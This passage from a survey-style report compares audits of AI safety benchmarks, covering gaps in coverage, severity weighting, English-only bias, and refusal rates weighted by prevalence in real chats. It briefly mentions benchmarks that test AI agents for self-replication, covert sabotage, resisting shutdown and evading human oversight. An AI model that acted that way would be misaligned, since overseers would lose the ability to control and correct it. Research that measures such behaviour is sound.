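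Solanke acknowledges that nobody has counted the repeated names across the whole catalogue, so we can't say how often one name has several definitions. The examples show that this happens with common statistics. Shared names may also hide differences within agent safety, where 12 of the 40 benchmarks covered by Li, Fung and colleagues use ASR or a close variant as their main statistic.

### Where the audits agree

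The audits use such different lists that a gap found in one may not appear in another. Iyer and colleagues include a row for service disruption, but Li, Fung and colleagues have no such category among their ten risks. Robustness has no dedicated benchmark in the agent audit, but it is a common name for a statistic in Solanke's catalogue, where it usually means staying safe under attack.

Some gaps also come from which benchmarks an audit includes. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compares six benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, with 13 capabilities listed in the EU's code of practice for AI. It reports no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or AI research. But most of the six benchmarks test general knowledge or reasoning. Li, Fung and colleagues list six agent benchmarks for loss of control, including one for self-replication and others for covert sabotage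 and resisting shutdown. Other benchmarks therefore cover at least two of the three areas in which *Bench-2-CoP* found no questions.

The audits agree more about severity, which few benchmarks take into account. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Li, Fung and colleagues found that only two of the 40 agent benchmarks they reviewed give more weight to more serious failures.

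The audits also suggest that few benchmarks test languages other than English or cover non-Western settings. Solanke counts 165 of 195 benchmarks (85%) as English-only. Li, Fung and colleagues describe the definitions of harm in agent benchmarks as overwhelmingly Western. Bennion and colleagues mention the same bias in their five datasets, but neither group measured it.

Most benchmarks test dangers that their builders already had in mind. Yu and colleagues put 170 of 210 benchmarks (81%) in this group and found only two that look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. One reason is that a fixed set of prompts needs a scoring rule, which is hard to write for a failure that nobody has imagined. The large catalogues probably share many benchmarks, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

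### Coverage, quality and real use

An audit can show that a benchmark includes a harm, but not that it tests the harm well. InjecAgent counts as full coverage of its cells in Iyer and colleagues' table, but it couldn't distinguish ten of the twelve models that Li, Fung and colleagues ran on it. Finding this out requires running the models. A category would also count as covered if its prompts were too easy or the judge was unreliable on it.

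A complete list also doesn't necessarily match the harm that people encounter. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with four categories from AIR-Bench. For each category, they multiply the share of requests that Claude 3 Haiku doesn't refuse by the category's prevalence in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Two of the paper's results don't follow from this formula, so the last column here is recalculated.

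| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence in WildChat | Expected unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The refusal rates differ by at most 17 points, but the expected number of unrefused requests is about 800 times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, mostly because sexual content is about 120 times as prevalent.

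These estimates assume that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses AIR-Bench's prompts, which may be wrong if the benchmark's prompts are more blatant. They also don't account for differences in severity. For agents, even a rough estimate would be difficult because, according to Li, Fung and colleagues, nobody has checked the benchmarks' results against records of real incidents.
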